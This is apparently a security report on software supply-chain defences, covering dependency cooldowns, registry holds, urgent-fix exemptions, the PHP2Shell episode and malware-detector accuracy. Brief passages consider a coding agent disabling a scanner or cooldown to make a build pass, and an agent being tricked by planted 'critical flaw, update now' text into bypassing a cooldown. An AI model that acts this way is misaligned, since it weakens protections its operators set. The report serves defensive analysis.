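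The break-even figure compares an eight-day wait only with no wait, so it is a poor guide to the best length. The next table gives the agent's yearly total in flaw-days for two values of X.

| Wait | X = 2,300 | X = 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 1,172 |
| 1 day | 135 | 600 |
| 3 days | 144 | 437 |
| 8 days | 245 | 435 |

If a compromise does as much harm as 2,300 flaw-days, waiting eight days leads to as much total harm as not waiting, while waiting one day leads to little more than half as much. An eight-day wait is less harmful than a three-day wait only if a compromise does more harm than about 11,800 flaw-days. The model therefore supports waiting for almost any agent that installs this fast, and a short wait for most of them.

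### How far to trust the inputs

Savio describes the inputs as assumptions and says the figure of 12,000 could plausibly be 6,000 or 30,000. Some of the inputs are more doubtful than others, especially for agents.

The model assumes that the service installs security fixes within a day but takes up to a week to install other releases, which is consistent only if a daily check for known flaws triggers immediate upgrades. If fixes also waited for the weekly update, each would take 3.5 days on average even without a cooldown. An eight-day wait would then add 4.5 days per flaw instead of seven, and Savio's break-even would fall to about 7,800. An organisation that usually takes longer than eight days to install fixes would lose almost nothing by waiting. This probably applies to many organisations, since the median dependency in Datadog's survey was 278 days out of date. Exempting security fixes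 from the cooldown, as Dependabot does, would also avoid most of the harm from waiting.

The figure of 0.1 malicious releases a year is a guess, and the break-even is inversely proportional to it. If the true figure were one a year, the agent's break-even would be 230 flaw-days. Savio chose 0.1 for a team that already uses lockfiles and reviews new dependencies. An agent that starts projects without a lockfile and chooses packages by itself has neither protection, so its figure for malicious releases should be higher.

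Savio's assumed removal delays leave 48% of malicious releases available after one day and 21% after seven. In Santos-Grueiro's data, at most 12% of the 41 reconstructed releases were still available after a day and 2% after a week, while 24% of the advisory collection had no advisory after a day and 17% after a week. Savio's assumptions therefore greatly overstate how many releases remain available after one day, but are close to the advisory data for longer waits.

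The measured delays strengthen the case for a short wait and weaken the case for a long one. Extending an agent's wait from one day to seven adds 150 flaw-days a year. With Savio's delays, the extension is worthwhile if a compromise is worse than 5,500 flaw-days. That threshold rises to about 15,000 with the 41 releases and 21,000 with the advisory data. Extending the wait to only three days would have stopped the same 40 releases as a seven-day wait while adding 50 flaw-days a year, which lowers the threshold to about 5,100. These datasets leave out attacks that nobody has found, so the benefit of a longer wait may be greater than estimated here.

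A project's own resolver chooses the versions of its transitive dependencies, and pnpm's documentation says explicitly that the wait covers them. Savio also claims that a cooldown does nothing about these dependencies because somebody else's lockfile fixes their versions, but that is wrong for the tools discussed here.

Savio also argues that lockfiles already provide much of the protection, because they store a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each package file. A hash shows that a file has not changed since the project first recorded it. If the project updates to a malicious version, the lockfile records that version's hash.

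Savio would rather install new versions at once and hold them in testing before they reach the live service. This protects the live service and its customers, but not the machine that runs the tests. An agent's machine may hold the passwords and publishing keys that the attacker wants, so for agents at least part of the wait has to come before installation.

The evidence favours a strict wait of one to three days for agents. A one-day wait has very little downside and would have stopped most of the documented attacks. Three days is the better choice where security fixes can bypass the wait, because it would have stopped four more of the 41 releases. A week is reasonable for machines with valuable credentials, although the further gain in the data is small.

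### What waiting cannot stop

Waiting works only if somebody examines the new version in the meantime and the registry acts before the wait ends. (The discussion of registries below covers what happens if everyone waits.) A long-dwell attack can remain undetected until after the wait is over. The xz backdoor was available for about five weeks, so even a 30-day cooldown would have ended too early. In Savio's model, the slowest fifth of attacks take an average of 60 days to find. Stopping half of those would require a wait of about 42 days, which would add more than 1,000 flaw-days a year.

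An attacker can also delay the malware itself. Code that does nothing for the first two weeks causes no crashes or strange network traffic during a seven-day cooldown, so users have nothing to notice. The common waiting times are public, so an attacker can easily choose a longer delay. Scanners that read a package's code can still find the malware before it starts, and the delay gives them more time. Attackers have had little reason to accept that risk while so many machines install new versions immediately, but that may change as cooldowns spread.

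A package can also start out harmless and have malware added in a later version. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) examined 240 malicious npm packages with names resembling those of legitimate ones. In 32 of them (13.3%), the attacker added the malware at least five days after the first release. The timing is approximate, because the researchers estimated it from the last version published before npm removed the package.

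A cooldown still applies in such cases because it uses the age of each version, not the age of the package. When an attacker adds malware to a package that has been popular for ten years, the new version has to wait like any other. It gets through only if nobody notices the change before the wait ends. A rule that checks only whether a package is new would miss that version. Savio suggests such a rule, which would apply the cooldown only to packages not yet in the lockfile. It would have let the malicious versions of LiteLLM and chalk into any project that already used those packages.

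The chance that somebody notices a malicious version depends partly on how many people watch the package. Automated scanners also check obscure packages, such as plain-crypto-js in the axios attack, so a week without reported problems is some evidence of safety even for a package nobody watches, though Savio argues that it is none. But scanners do not seem to catch everything quickly, since hundreds of malicious versions went a month without an advisory.

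Mirrors can defeat a cooldown even when the registry removes a malicious version quickly. Suppose npm removes one after three hours, but a company's mirror has already copied it and does not delete it. A developer with a seven-day cooldown is safe for a week, but on the eighth day the version is old enough and the package manager installs it from the mirror.

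## Letting urgent security fixes through

Because a cooldown also lengthens the patch window, many tools let some releases skip the wait. An attacker who can pass off a malicious release as an urgent fix may be able to get it through without the wait too.

### How soon attackers exploit a disclosed flaw

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes the most widely quoted estimates of the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known exploitation. *Patch Fast, But Let It Bake* (Heffner, 2026) gives Mandiant's averages as 63 days in 2018–19 and about five days in 2023. *2026 Supply Chain Vulnerability Report* (Dikbiyik, 2026), citing Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, gives the 2025 average as minus seven days, which means that exploitation began, on average, a week before disclosure.

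Quick patching can still protect users when the average time from disclosure to exploitation is negative, although Dikbiyik concludes that the exploitation window "no longer exists". Suppose attackers start using nine flaws three days after disclosure and a tenth 97 days before it. The average is minus seven days, but a user who installs every fix within two days of disclosure avoids the attacks on nine of the ten flaws.

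The average also covers only flaws that somebody exploited. Of more than 48,000 flaws published in 2025, attackers exploited about 800, or one in 60. If the 25 flaws a year in Savio's cost model are typical, attackers somewhere will exploit one of them about every two and a half years. Most of the harm from waiting therefore comes from delaying a few fixes, but it's hard to tell on the first day which ones they are.

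The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws with confirmed exploitation, which can help identify urgent fixes. It added 245 entries in 2025. On the day a flaw is disclosed, its absence from the catalogue is only weak evidence that the fix can wait, because attackers may not have started yet or nobody may have noticed them. Heffner says that attackers exploit a large share of the listed flaws on the day they become public, and most of them within a month.

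### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Servers usually get PHP from a hosting company or an operating system's packages rather than from npm or PyPI, but their owners still had to choose between installing brand-new code and staying on a vulnerable version.

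The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of the flaws to 2024, when a developer noticed signs of it while fixing another problem. Nobody knew how to exploit it, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the work stalled repeatedly. On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif, which was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, reported a way to run code remotely. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (2026) partly credits AI for Calif's working attacks. The developers needed 71 days to release the fixes, which they shared with the largest web hosts before the public.

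The flaws' identification numbers began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, two days before the planned release. The developers brought the release forward by a day, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). The fixes came out at 13:40 UTC on 21 October, according to a joint statement by the EU's cybersecurity agency cited in EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

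For almost 23 hours, the public knew that serious flaws existed but could not get the fixes. Some sites switched to maintenance mode, and governments across Europe took servers offline. Administrators shared settings that might reduce the risk, but *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard as saying that "the only mitigation is patching / upgrading PHP".

Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, reports that Amazon later found an exploitation attempt from 17 October in the records of its honeypots (decoy servers set up to attract attacks). Because this was three days before the leak, Whittaker suggests that the attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. On the decoys described in OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), the first suspicious request arrived about seven hours after the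 leak. A second type of attack began less than three hours after the fixes came out. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, also dates the start of mass activity to shortly after the release. PHP2Shell's time to exploitation, measured from disclosure to the first attempt, was minus four days, but most of the activity came after the fixes were available.

By the morning of 26 October, the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The busiest hour up to then came that morning. Confirmed successes were rare. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 attacks that gained a command line on a decoy server, but Karimi had set the server up to make the attack easy. Unit 42 withdrew a statement linking PHP2Shell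 to an attack on a European government agency.

Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government. That would be a successful targeted attack, which is consistent with there having been no mass break-ins.

In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of confirmed break-ins doesn't show that waiting would have been safe, because the biggest hosts had the fixes early, some sites were offline, and the flaws were hard to exploit. On the day of release, nobody could know how long attackers would need to build a reliable exploit. The security company Trail of Bits soon had one that its chief executive called "production-grade", but did not release it. A server with a seven-day wait would have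 stayed vulnerable until 28 October, through that busiest hour.

People who had installed the first fix still had more patches to install. On 19 November, PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws, including one that resulted from an incomplete October fix, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

### When the scanner and the cooldown block each other

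Many projects run a scanner that checks their packages against a live database of advisories, which are published notices of flaws that list the affected and fixed versions. If the scanner finds a vulnerable version, it fails the build. *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* describes how this can collide with a cooldown, using uv, the scanner pip-audit and the Python library cryptography:

1. An advisory appears for version 46.0.6, and the maintainers release a fix, 46.0.7, on the same day.
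2. The nightly update runs. uv ignores 46.0.7 because it is too young, so the lockfile stays on 46.0.6.
3. pip-audit finds 46.0.6 in the advisory database and fails the build.
4. A developer changes the manifest to require 46.0.7 or later. uv reports that no solution exists, because the cooldown still hides 46.0.7.

Until the cooldown ends, the build fails for every change to the project, even changes unrelated to cryptography. If 25 flaws a year were disclosed at random times and each was fixed the same day, an eight-day cooldown would leave at least one fix blocked 42% of the time, a three-day cooldown 19%, and a one-day cooldown 7%.

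Developers can exempt individual packages from the cooldown in uv, so Savio's claim that waiting is the only option is too strong. The greater danger is that a developer in a hurry will switch off the scanner or remove the cooldown. A coding agent told to get the build passing could do the same, because both settings are often in files it can edit.

### Four ways to let a fix through

| Method | Who can trigger it | How an attacker might abuse it | What an agent should be allowed to do |
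|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption based on an advisory | Anyone who can get an advisory into the database | Submit a false advisory, or publish malware as a later version than the real fix | Install the exact version listed as the fix |
| List of exempt packages | Anyone who can edit the project's settings | Steal the credentials of a package on the list | Read the list but not change it |
| Explicit request for one version | Anyone who can run the package manager | Trick a person or an agent with a fake warning | Suggest the command for a person to run |
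| Human approval | The approvers | Rush the approvers or flood them with requests | Prepare the request but not approve it |

Dependabot's default three-day cooldown applies only to routine updates, and GitHub says that security updates "still open immediately". For a security update, Dependabot also makes pnpm and Yarn ignore the project's own cooldown, so if the fix requires a new version of another package, that version can skip the wait too.

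Hex, the package manager for the language Elixir, lifts the cooldown for a package when an advisory covers the version in the lockfile. This lets the fix through automatically, but it also exempts every other new version of the package. If an attacker stole the maintainer's credentials a day after a flaw became public and published a malicious version numbered just above the fix, projects still on the vulnerable version could install it at once. Savio proposes a narrower exemption for versions that fix a listed flaw. Even that could be too broad if the tool counts every version after the first fixed one as a fix, so the tool should accept only the exact fixed version named in the advisory.

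A security advisory could be false. In the axios and ChainDrop attacks, the attackers controlled maintainers' GitHub accounts and could have used them to write a convincing advisory. An advisory is independent evidence only if someone outside the project has checked it.

Savio predicts that lists of packages exempt from the cooldown will keep growing, because every urgent fix adds a line and nobody removes it. Within a year, the list would cover the most security-critical packages, where a malicious release would do the most damage. Santos-Grueiro provides some evidence from a different setting, pnpm's rule against releases with weaker publication records. Of 4,516 public projects that used the rule, 37% had exemptions. Most of these named an exact version, which is safer, but 290 projects exempted whole packages. A cooldown exemption for a whole package never expires, whereas one for an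 exact version stops mattering once that version is old enough.

Some package managers let users skip the cooldown by explicit request. Cargo, the package manager for Rust, has an experimental cooldown with no exemption list. A user who wants version 1.5.10 of a package called foo before its cooldown ends can run `cargo update foo --precise 1.5.10`, and the lockfile records the choice. Later versions still have to wait. Bundler, Ruby's package manager, lets users set the cooldown to zero for a single run, which is riskier because every package updated in that run skips the wait.

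The command works for any version, even one that fixes nothing. An agent might read "critical flaw, update to 1.5.10 immediately" in a web page or a bug report and run the command. If agents can do this without permission, anyone who convinces an agent that an update is urgent can get it to bypass the cooldown.

**Human approval.** A person can check whether an advisory is real if they look it up themselves instead of following a link in the request. Approval works best when requests are rare. One service with 25 fixes a year needs an approval about every two weeks. An organisation with 40 such services that share no packages would need 1,000 a year, or about four per working day, and approvers might stop looking closely. If verified advisories went through automatically, people would only need to review the doubtful cases.

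An "urgent" label on a release should carry little weight. Suppose every malicious release in Savio's model posed as a security fix. With 25 genuine fixes and 0.1 malicious releases a year, about one in 250 apparent fixes would be malicious, and installing it early would usually lead to a compromise. About one in 60 disclosed flaws is exploited anywhere, and the chance that attackers use a given flaw against a particular service within a few days is much lower. The 0.1 is a guess, but on these figures, skipping the wait for every apparent fix could easily do more harm than good. The case for skipping it is stronger when exploitation is confirmed or there is an independent advisory.

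### semver 6.3.1: a genuine fix that looked like an attack

A fix that is exempt from the cooldown can still fail another check. In June 2023, the maintainers of semver fixed a flaw that let an attacker slow a program to a halt with a specially written version number, and released the fix as 7.5.2 with a signed build record. In July, a maintainer published the same fix for the older 6.x series by hand as 6.3.1, without a build record. If pnpm's optional rule is turned on, pnpm rejects 6.3.1 for lacking the record, because the rule compares each release with everything the package published earlier, even in a newer series.

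The false alarm affects many projects because semver has about a billion downloads a week and its most popular version is 6.3.1, the newest 6.x release. Santos-Grueiro found 994 public projects that exempt this exact version. Recent versions of pnpm try to avoid a failed install by choosing the newest release that passes the check. A project that accepts any 6.x version could then get an older release that still has the flaw.

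Relaxing the rule would also let attacks through. Santos-Grueiro tested an alternative that compares releases only within the same series. It accepts semver 6.3.1, but it also accepts axios 0.30.4, one of the malicious versions from March 2026. The genuine axios 0.30.3 came from the same account and also lacked a build record, so the rule cannot distinguish the two. A project that exempted all of axios to get 0.30.3 would have let in 0.30.4 too.

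People can use evidence that the rule ignores. In April 2026 the maintainers of uuid, a library for generating identifiers, released the same security fix for three older release series. They published 13.0.1 by hand, and pnpm blocked it. Minutes later the other two releases came through the project's usual automated system, which suggested that 13.0.1 was genuine. Five days later the maintainers republished the fix through that system as 13.0.2, which pnpm accepts.

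### What to do when a fix arrives today

An agent can do the first three steps and prepare the update. A person should approve any exemption that isn't based on a verified advisory.

1. Check whether the lockfile contains an affected version, including among transitive dependencies, and whether the project uses the vulnerable part. If not, let the normal cooldown run.
2. Look for an advisory that lists the exact fixed version and that somebody outside the project has reviewed. If the only evidence is the release notes or a message, wait until someone can confirm it.
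3. Find out whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether a working exploit is public, or whether anyone on the internet could reach the flaw without logging in. If none of these applies, a wait of one to three days is reasonable.
4. If any of them applies, exempt that exact version and leave every other check on. Test it first on a machine without passwords or publishing keys, then install it the same day. If another check blocks it, have a person investigate before adding a second exemption.
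5. If no fix is available yet, switch off the vulnerable feature or restrict access to the service.
6. Remove the exemption once the version is older than the cooldown, and keep watching for a corrected fix.

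## Holding new releases at the registry

A cooldown protects only the machines where somebody has set one. With a registry hold, the registry waits after receiving a version before letting anyone install it. The hold covers every user, including a coding agent that runs a plain install command in a fresh environment.

A hold can also be shorter than a cooldown and still stop the same attack. A cooldown has to outlast the removal delay, D, because the malicious version stays available until the registry acts. A hold only has to outlast the time to the first alarm, because the registry can then extend it while staff investigate. In the axios attack, the first alarm came after 39 minutes, while D was almost three hours.

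### Approval by a maintainer

GitHub made an approval step for new npm releases generally available in May 2026, according to its post *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*. A maintainer or a build system can send a new version to a staging area without two-factor authentication (2FA), which adds a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key, to the usual login. A maintainer must then use 2FA to approve the version before anyone can install it. According to npm, the maintainer can download and inspect the staged file before approving it.

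GitHub recommends combining staged publishing with trusted publishing, in which a build system proves its identity to the registry instead of storing a long-lived token. The maintainer can limit the build system to staging, and npm then rejects its attempts to publish directly.

This setup stops an attacker who controls only the build system. The attacker behind ChainDrop published the malicious keyv through the project's own release system, and staging would have held that version for approval. Staging would also stop a package worm from spreading through publishers who require approval, if they have no other token that can publish directly.

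Approval gives much less protection when the attacker changes a release that the maintainer is expecting. If malware on the build server alters version 2.4.1 of a package before uploading it, the staging page still shows the right name, version and publisher, so the maintainer approves it. Only a comparison of the finished package with its source code would reveal the change. A commenter in InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) points out that signatures have the same weakness, because a compromised build system will sign malware too.

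An attacker who tricks the maintainer into giving up the second factor can approve the release. GitHub's advice to approve from a trusted device matters because the axios attacker had spyware on the maintainer's computer. Approval also doesn't stop a malicious maintainer, as in the xz attack.

Maintainers might also approve releases too hastily. npm is introducing batch approval, which lets a maintainer release up to 100 packages with one 2FA challenge. That is convenient for a project like TanStack, but one careless approval could release malicious versions of all 42 packages that the attacker compromised there.

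Staged publishing is optional, so it protects users only if the maintainers of the packages they install have turned it on.

### Scanning before a version becomes available

Since July 2026, npm has automatically scanned new releases for malware before publishing them, which usually takes about five minutes. In *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?*, OpenSourceMalware welcomes the change but argues that npm moved an existing scan earlier without improving it, so the scan will still miss the same malware. GitHub had written in April 2026 that it already scanned every npm version for malware.

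That is true of malware that the scanner misses, but the timing of the scan matters a great deal for malware that it recognises. Under the April arrangement, a person confirmed each detection before npm acted, and users could install the package in the meantime. If the scanner took five minutes and the reviewer two hours, the exposure window was over two hours, whereas a scan before release reduces it to zero.

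OpenSourceMalware also sees a contradiction between human review and a five-minute scan. GitHub had explained that npm receives over 30,000 packages a day, so wrongly flagging even 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases. But a five-minute scan is compatible with human review if only flagged versions wait for a person, and GitHub says npm may hold a version for manual review. In the announcement, GitHub doesn't say how many legitimate releases npm holds, how long they wait or what share of malware the scan catches.

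OpenSourceMalware expects the scan to catch known malware and simple credential theft. It expects the scan to miss malicious code that activates only on a certain date or in a certain place, or that sits in the project's source repository instead of the package. It also expects the scan to miss a malicious update released weeks after a clean first version, but this is less convincing because npm scans the update too.

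ChainDrop got past npm one week after the announcement. This is a bad sign but not conclusive, because the announcement gives no start date for the scan, which may not have covered every release yet.

Scanning works best once somebody has identified the malware. During the Shai-Hulud outbreak of September 2025, npm blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm, which stopped it from copying itself, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025).

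### A fixed wait for every release

Neither npm nor PyPI makes every release wait for a fixed time. Debian comes closest, holding packages for two to ten days before they enter "testing". People who choose to run "unstable" get them immediately. The uploader chooses the urgency that determines the wait, and a reader of Brockmeier's article asked what would stop an attacker from abusing this. Even at the highest urgency, a package has to wait two days.

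In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson proposes a similar queue for language registries. During the wait, the registry would run its own checks, give outside scanners access, publish the changes since the previous version and let volunteers try the release. It would also notify all of the package's maintainers, so that a maintainer whose credentials were stolen would learn about the unauthorised release in time to stop it.

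Notification works only if it reaches the real maintainer. InfoQ quotes a commenter who bought the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars. A password reset would then have been enough to send code to about 70,000 companies, and any warning email would have gone to the domain's new owner. A protection that npm added in June 2026 has the same weakness. According to GitHub, high-impact accounts become read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a 2FA recovery code, but nobody will object in that time if the real author has stopped paying attention.

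### Quarantine after a report

PyPI quarantines a project only after a malicious version is available, so quarantine shortens D but can't prevent the first installs. Before PyPI introduced it in August 2024, administrators could respond to malware only by deleting the project, which is very hard to undo. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) explains that a quarantined project disappears from the list installers use and its owner can't change it, but an administrator can restore it. Because administrators can easily reverse a mistake, they can act on weaker evidence.

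By the end of 2024, PyPI had quarantined about 140 projects and cleared only one. People made those decisions, so they are weak evidence of how often an automatic quarantine would be wrong. PyPI suggested that an automatic quarantine should require reports from two trusted researchers, or from one researcher and one ordinary user. This would make it harder for one person to take down a project with a false report, but it would also delay the response until a second report arrives.

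Quarantine hides the whole project, including its clean versions. PyPI accepted this because it considered malicious releases in established projects rare. LiteLLM had such a release in March 2026. PyPI quarantined the project at around 13:00 UTC and had lifted the quarantine by 20:15, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). New installs, even of clean versions, would have failed for up to about seven hours.

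| Control | Delay for a harmless release | Attacks it can stop | Attacks it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer approval (npm, optional) | Until a maintainer approves | Publishing with only the build system's credentials | Malware added to an expected release; a stolen second factor; a malicious maintainer |
| Scan before release (npm) | Usually about five minutes | Malware that the scanner recognises, whoever published it | New or well-hidden malware |
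| Fixed wait (Debian "testing") | Two to ten days | Malware that somebody notices during the wait | Malware that nobody notices in time |
| Quarantine (PyPI) | None, unless somebody reports the project | Further installs after credible reports | All installs before the quarantine |

### The free-rider dispute

Paterson argues that cooldowns work only because other people install new versions first, get hacked and raise the alarm. Many of these people never chose to take that risk, because they hadn't heard of the cooldown setting or ran one install command outside the project where they had set it. A queue at the registry would treat everyone equally, and nobody would have to configure anything.

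In an online discussion of *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, William Woodruff agreed that people who wait to install new releases are free-riding, but on security companies rather than on victims. These companies make money by finding malware quickly, and they scan new releases whether or not anyone installs them. Paterson replied that people still get hacked while the scanners work, which "serves pretty much no purpose", so scanning should happen before releases are distributed. Woodruff accepted that holding releases in a queue is the more correct solution but thought it would be hard to introduce, partly because registries would have to decide which urgent fixes could skip the queue.

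People who wait also help those who don't, because attackers gain less from a malicious release that fewer machines install immediately.

Making everyone wait for a new release can still work if scanners detect the malware, because they can find it just as early when nobody has installed the release. If an attack can be discovered only through its victims, a hold merely postpones both the damage and the detection.

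Suppose half of all users install new releases immediately and half wait a day. Of every 100 attacks, scanners would find 80 within a day, and the other 20 would be discovered only through their victims. Without a hold, all 100 attacks could reach the users who install immediately, but none would reach those who wait. If the registry held every release for a day, scanners would catch 80 attacks before anyone could install them, but the other 20 could reach all users. The average user would be exposed to 20 attacks instead of 50.

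In this example, a hold reduces total exposure if the share of attacks that only victims can reveal is smaller than the share of users who install immediately. But users who already waited are worse off, because their exposure rises from zero to 20. They could avoid this by waiting another day after the hold ends. A cooldown that counts from upload would not help, because it would expire during the hold.

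### Who found the recent attacks

The evidence suggests that a victim detected the LiteLLM attack, although Woodruff named it as one that scanning companies had detected. FutureSearch, which sells AI research tools, says it was the first to report the attack to PyPI. An add-on in an engineer's code editor had installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency, and a bug in the malware crashed the machine. The engineer then used Claude Code, a coding agent, to find the cause. A security advisory on Openwall (2026) credits FutureSearch's Callum McMahon as the reporter.

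Some other cases support Woodruff. Scanners or researchers were the first to find the malware in axios, Telnyx and keyv. But the engineer who found the xz backdoor was running the compromised software. It isn't clear whether the malware in the Nx packages had affected the GitHub user who first warned about them.

Scanners or researchers found three of the six attacks, affected users found two, and the remaining case is unclear. Six famous cases are too few for a reliable percentage, and they show only who found each attack first. A scanner might well have found the LiteLLM malware later the same day, but seems much less likely to have found the xz backdoor.

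Outside researchers who scan packages for malware need access to new releases during the hold. Chainguard's *Hunting malware on package repositories* describes how researchers run detection systems for PyPI at their own expense and send it their findings. A registry that hid new releases from these researchers would lose many of its malware reports. But as participants in the online discussion noted, if anyone can claim to be a researcher, impatient users will install straight from the queue. If the registry instead selects the researchers, it will have to deal with leaks and complaints of favouritism.

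### How well detectors work

*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm package versions. The table uses some of the paper's results to estimate daily false alarms at a registry that receives 30,000 harmless releases a day, roughly npm's volume.

| Detector | Malicious versions missed | Harmless packages flagged | False alarms a day | Seconds per package |
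|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog, which follows data through the code | 10% | 2.5% | 740 | 2.6 |
| IntelGuard, a language model that compares code with known malware | 6% | 1.5% | 440 | Not given |
| GuardDog and IntelGuard, if both must agree | 14% | 0.4% | 120 | Not given |
| Packj, running the package and watching it | 5% | 64% | 19,200 | 18 |
| SocketAI, a language model that judges the code by itself | 56% | 0.7% | 210 | 146 |

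Speed is not the main obstacle. GuardDog could check 30,000 packages in about 21 hours on one machine, and SocketAI would need about 51 machines to keep up. Every measured time fits within five minutes, so OpenSourceMalware's claim that this limit rules out meaningful tests of running packages is too strong. However, a five-minute test of a running package would miss malware that stays inactive for hours.

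False alarms are a bigger problem. At one minute per check, a person would spend over 12 hours a day on GuardDog's false alarms, or two hours if GuardDog is combined with IntelGuard. These figures are probably too high for npm as a whole, because the harmless packages in the test were popular ones, which trigger more false alarms than average.

PyPI has far less staff time. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews in which PyPI's maintainers said they could spend about 20 minutes a week on false alarms. The researchers ran their own detector on 91,949 packages collected from PyPI over 37 days. When they set it to flag at most 0.1% of harmless packages, it raised about two false alarms a day but caught only 43% of the malware. At 1%, it caught 83% but raised 21 false alarms a day, or about two and a half hours of work a week. PyPI had abandoned an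 earlier scanning trial after two years because of false alarms.

Results on a fixed test set can also be too optimistic. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, GuardDog caught 94% of malicious PyPI packages in the main test but only 68% in a newer set. The study's own detector, PyGuard, caught 99% and 94%. Of the 19 packages PyGuard missed in the main test, eight contained no malicious code themselves but imported a malicious dependency, as the malicious axios versions did.

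Attackers may also start hiding their code better. In the npm test set, 80% of the malicious versions used no evasion technique, which the study attributes to the lack of mandatory scanning before publication. Now that npm scans packages before publishing them, attackers have more reason to use such techniques. When Montaruli and colleagues disguised malicious packages automatically, their best standard detector's success rate fell from 95% to 24%.

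None of these tests focuses on malicious updates to trusted packages, so the share of hijacked releases that a registry scan would catch remains unknown.

A registry could also hold a release whose publication record is weaker than those of the package's earlier releases. However, only 17.5% of the attacked packages in Santos-Grueiro's advisory collection had an earlier record to compare with.

### Packages that nobody watches

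A hold, like a cooldown, helps less with packages that few people watch. *CHASE* (2026) cites a PyPI package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service. It was available from March 2021 to November 2024, longer than any practical hold would last, and had 37,100 downloads.

Other malicious packages also go unnoticed for a while. *PyFEX* (2026) reports that a new detector flagged 222 PyPI packages as malicious. By then, the packages had been downloaded 91,648 times, an average of about 413 times each. Many of those downloads may not represent victims. Chainguard says that automated crawlers account for many downloads of packages that PyPI later removes.

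A registry scan covers both popular and obscure packages, but a wait alone does not. One participant in the online discussion suggested that the number of days is only a stand-in for review, and that the wait should instead end after a specific event. For example, a registry could release a version once three independent scanners have examined it. This might take minutes for a popular package. An obscure package would have to wait until the scanners examined it, so the registry would need the scanners' operators to agree to cover every package.

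### What a universal wait would cost maintainers

A hold is hardest on people who maintain several packages that depend on one another. If a new feature has to pass through a chain of four packages, and each must be available before its maintainer can release the next, a one-day hold delays the feature by up to four days, and a two-hour hold by up to eight hours. One of Brockmeier's readers proposed letting anyone who explicitly requests a new version download it immediately. That would solve the problem for maintainers, but an agent could make the same request.

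A hold also delays repairs. If a release breaks users' programs, the corrected version has to wait too, unless the maintainer gets an exception. But volunteers might find the fault during the first hold. Tanaka and colleagues cite research showing that developers respond to faulty releases by going back to older versions, and a wait can save them that work.

Security fixes are the hardest case. If the registry publishes the changes in each queued release, as Paterson suggests, attackers can study a fix before users can install it. Another reader noted that language models make it easier to find the flaw that a fix corrects and write an exploit. A registry therefore has to release security fixes quickly or keep their contents private during the review.

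Somebody must decide which releases qualify as urgent. If publishers claimed urgency for 1% of npm's releases, staff would have to make about 300 decisions a day. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI has one full-time safety employee, supported by volunteers and outside reporters. Paterson points out that Debian has run a queue for decades on a modest budget, and suggests charging companies for faster reviews. But Debian's costs are a poor guide to what a queue would cost npm or PyPI, because anyone can publish on those registries, while Debian accepts packages only from a limited group of trusted people.

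### How long a hold should be

The most useful data would be how long scanners take to find malicious releases before anyone installs them. Existing figures combine detections by scanners with detections by victims. A registry could run a trial that gives outside scanners early access and records when each one flags a release that later proves malicious. It should also publish how many harmless releases it holds and how long their reviews take.

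To estimate how often a hold would delay maintainers, the registry could count how often they use their own new release in another package within an hour or a day. PyPI did something similar before it stopped accepting new files for releases more than 14 days old. According to Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security*, PyPI checked how many projects had added files for Python 3.14 that late and found only 56 out of 15,000.

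If the hold is meant to give maintainers time to object, their response times matter too. One commenter in InfoQ's article proposed plotting how long maintainers of compromised projects take to start fixing the problem and setting the wait just beyond the point where the curve flattens.

For now, the best guide to how long a hold should last is the time to the first alarm in the five attacks where it is known. A one-hour hold would have lasted past the first alarm in two of the attacks. A two-hour hold would have done so in all five, though by only two minutes in the slowest case. The LiteLLM alarm would probably have come later if nobody had installed the release. Scanners with early access to held releases might have raised some of the other alarms sooner.

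A trial hold of two to four hours looks reasonable if outside scanners can access the held releases and verified security fixes have a fast route through. The case for making every release wait a day or more is weaker, because the longer wait would burden maintainers much more and nobody has measured how many more attacks scanners would find in the extra time.

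## Rolling out updates in stages

When a cooldown or a registry hold ends, everyone can install the new version at the same time. A phased rollout gives it to a small share of users first and to the rest over hours or days, so a problem caught early affects fewer of them. Users of a registry can stagger their installs this way, and so can a single organisation with many machines or agents. The organisation can also choose which machines go first and watch them closely.

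### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

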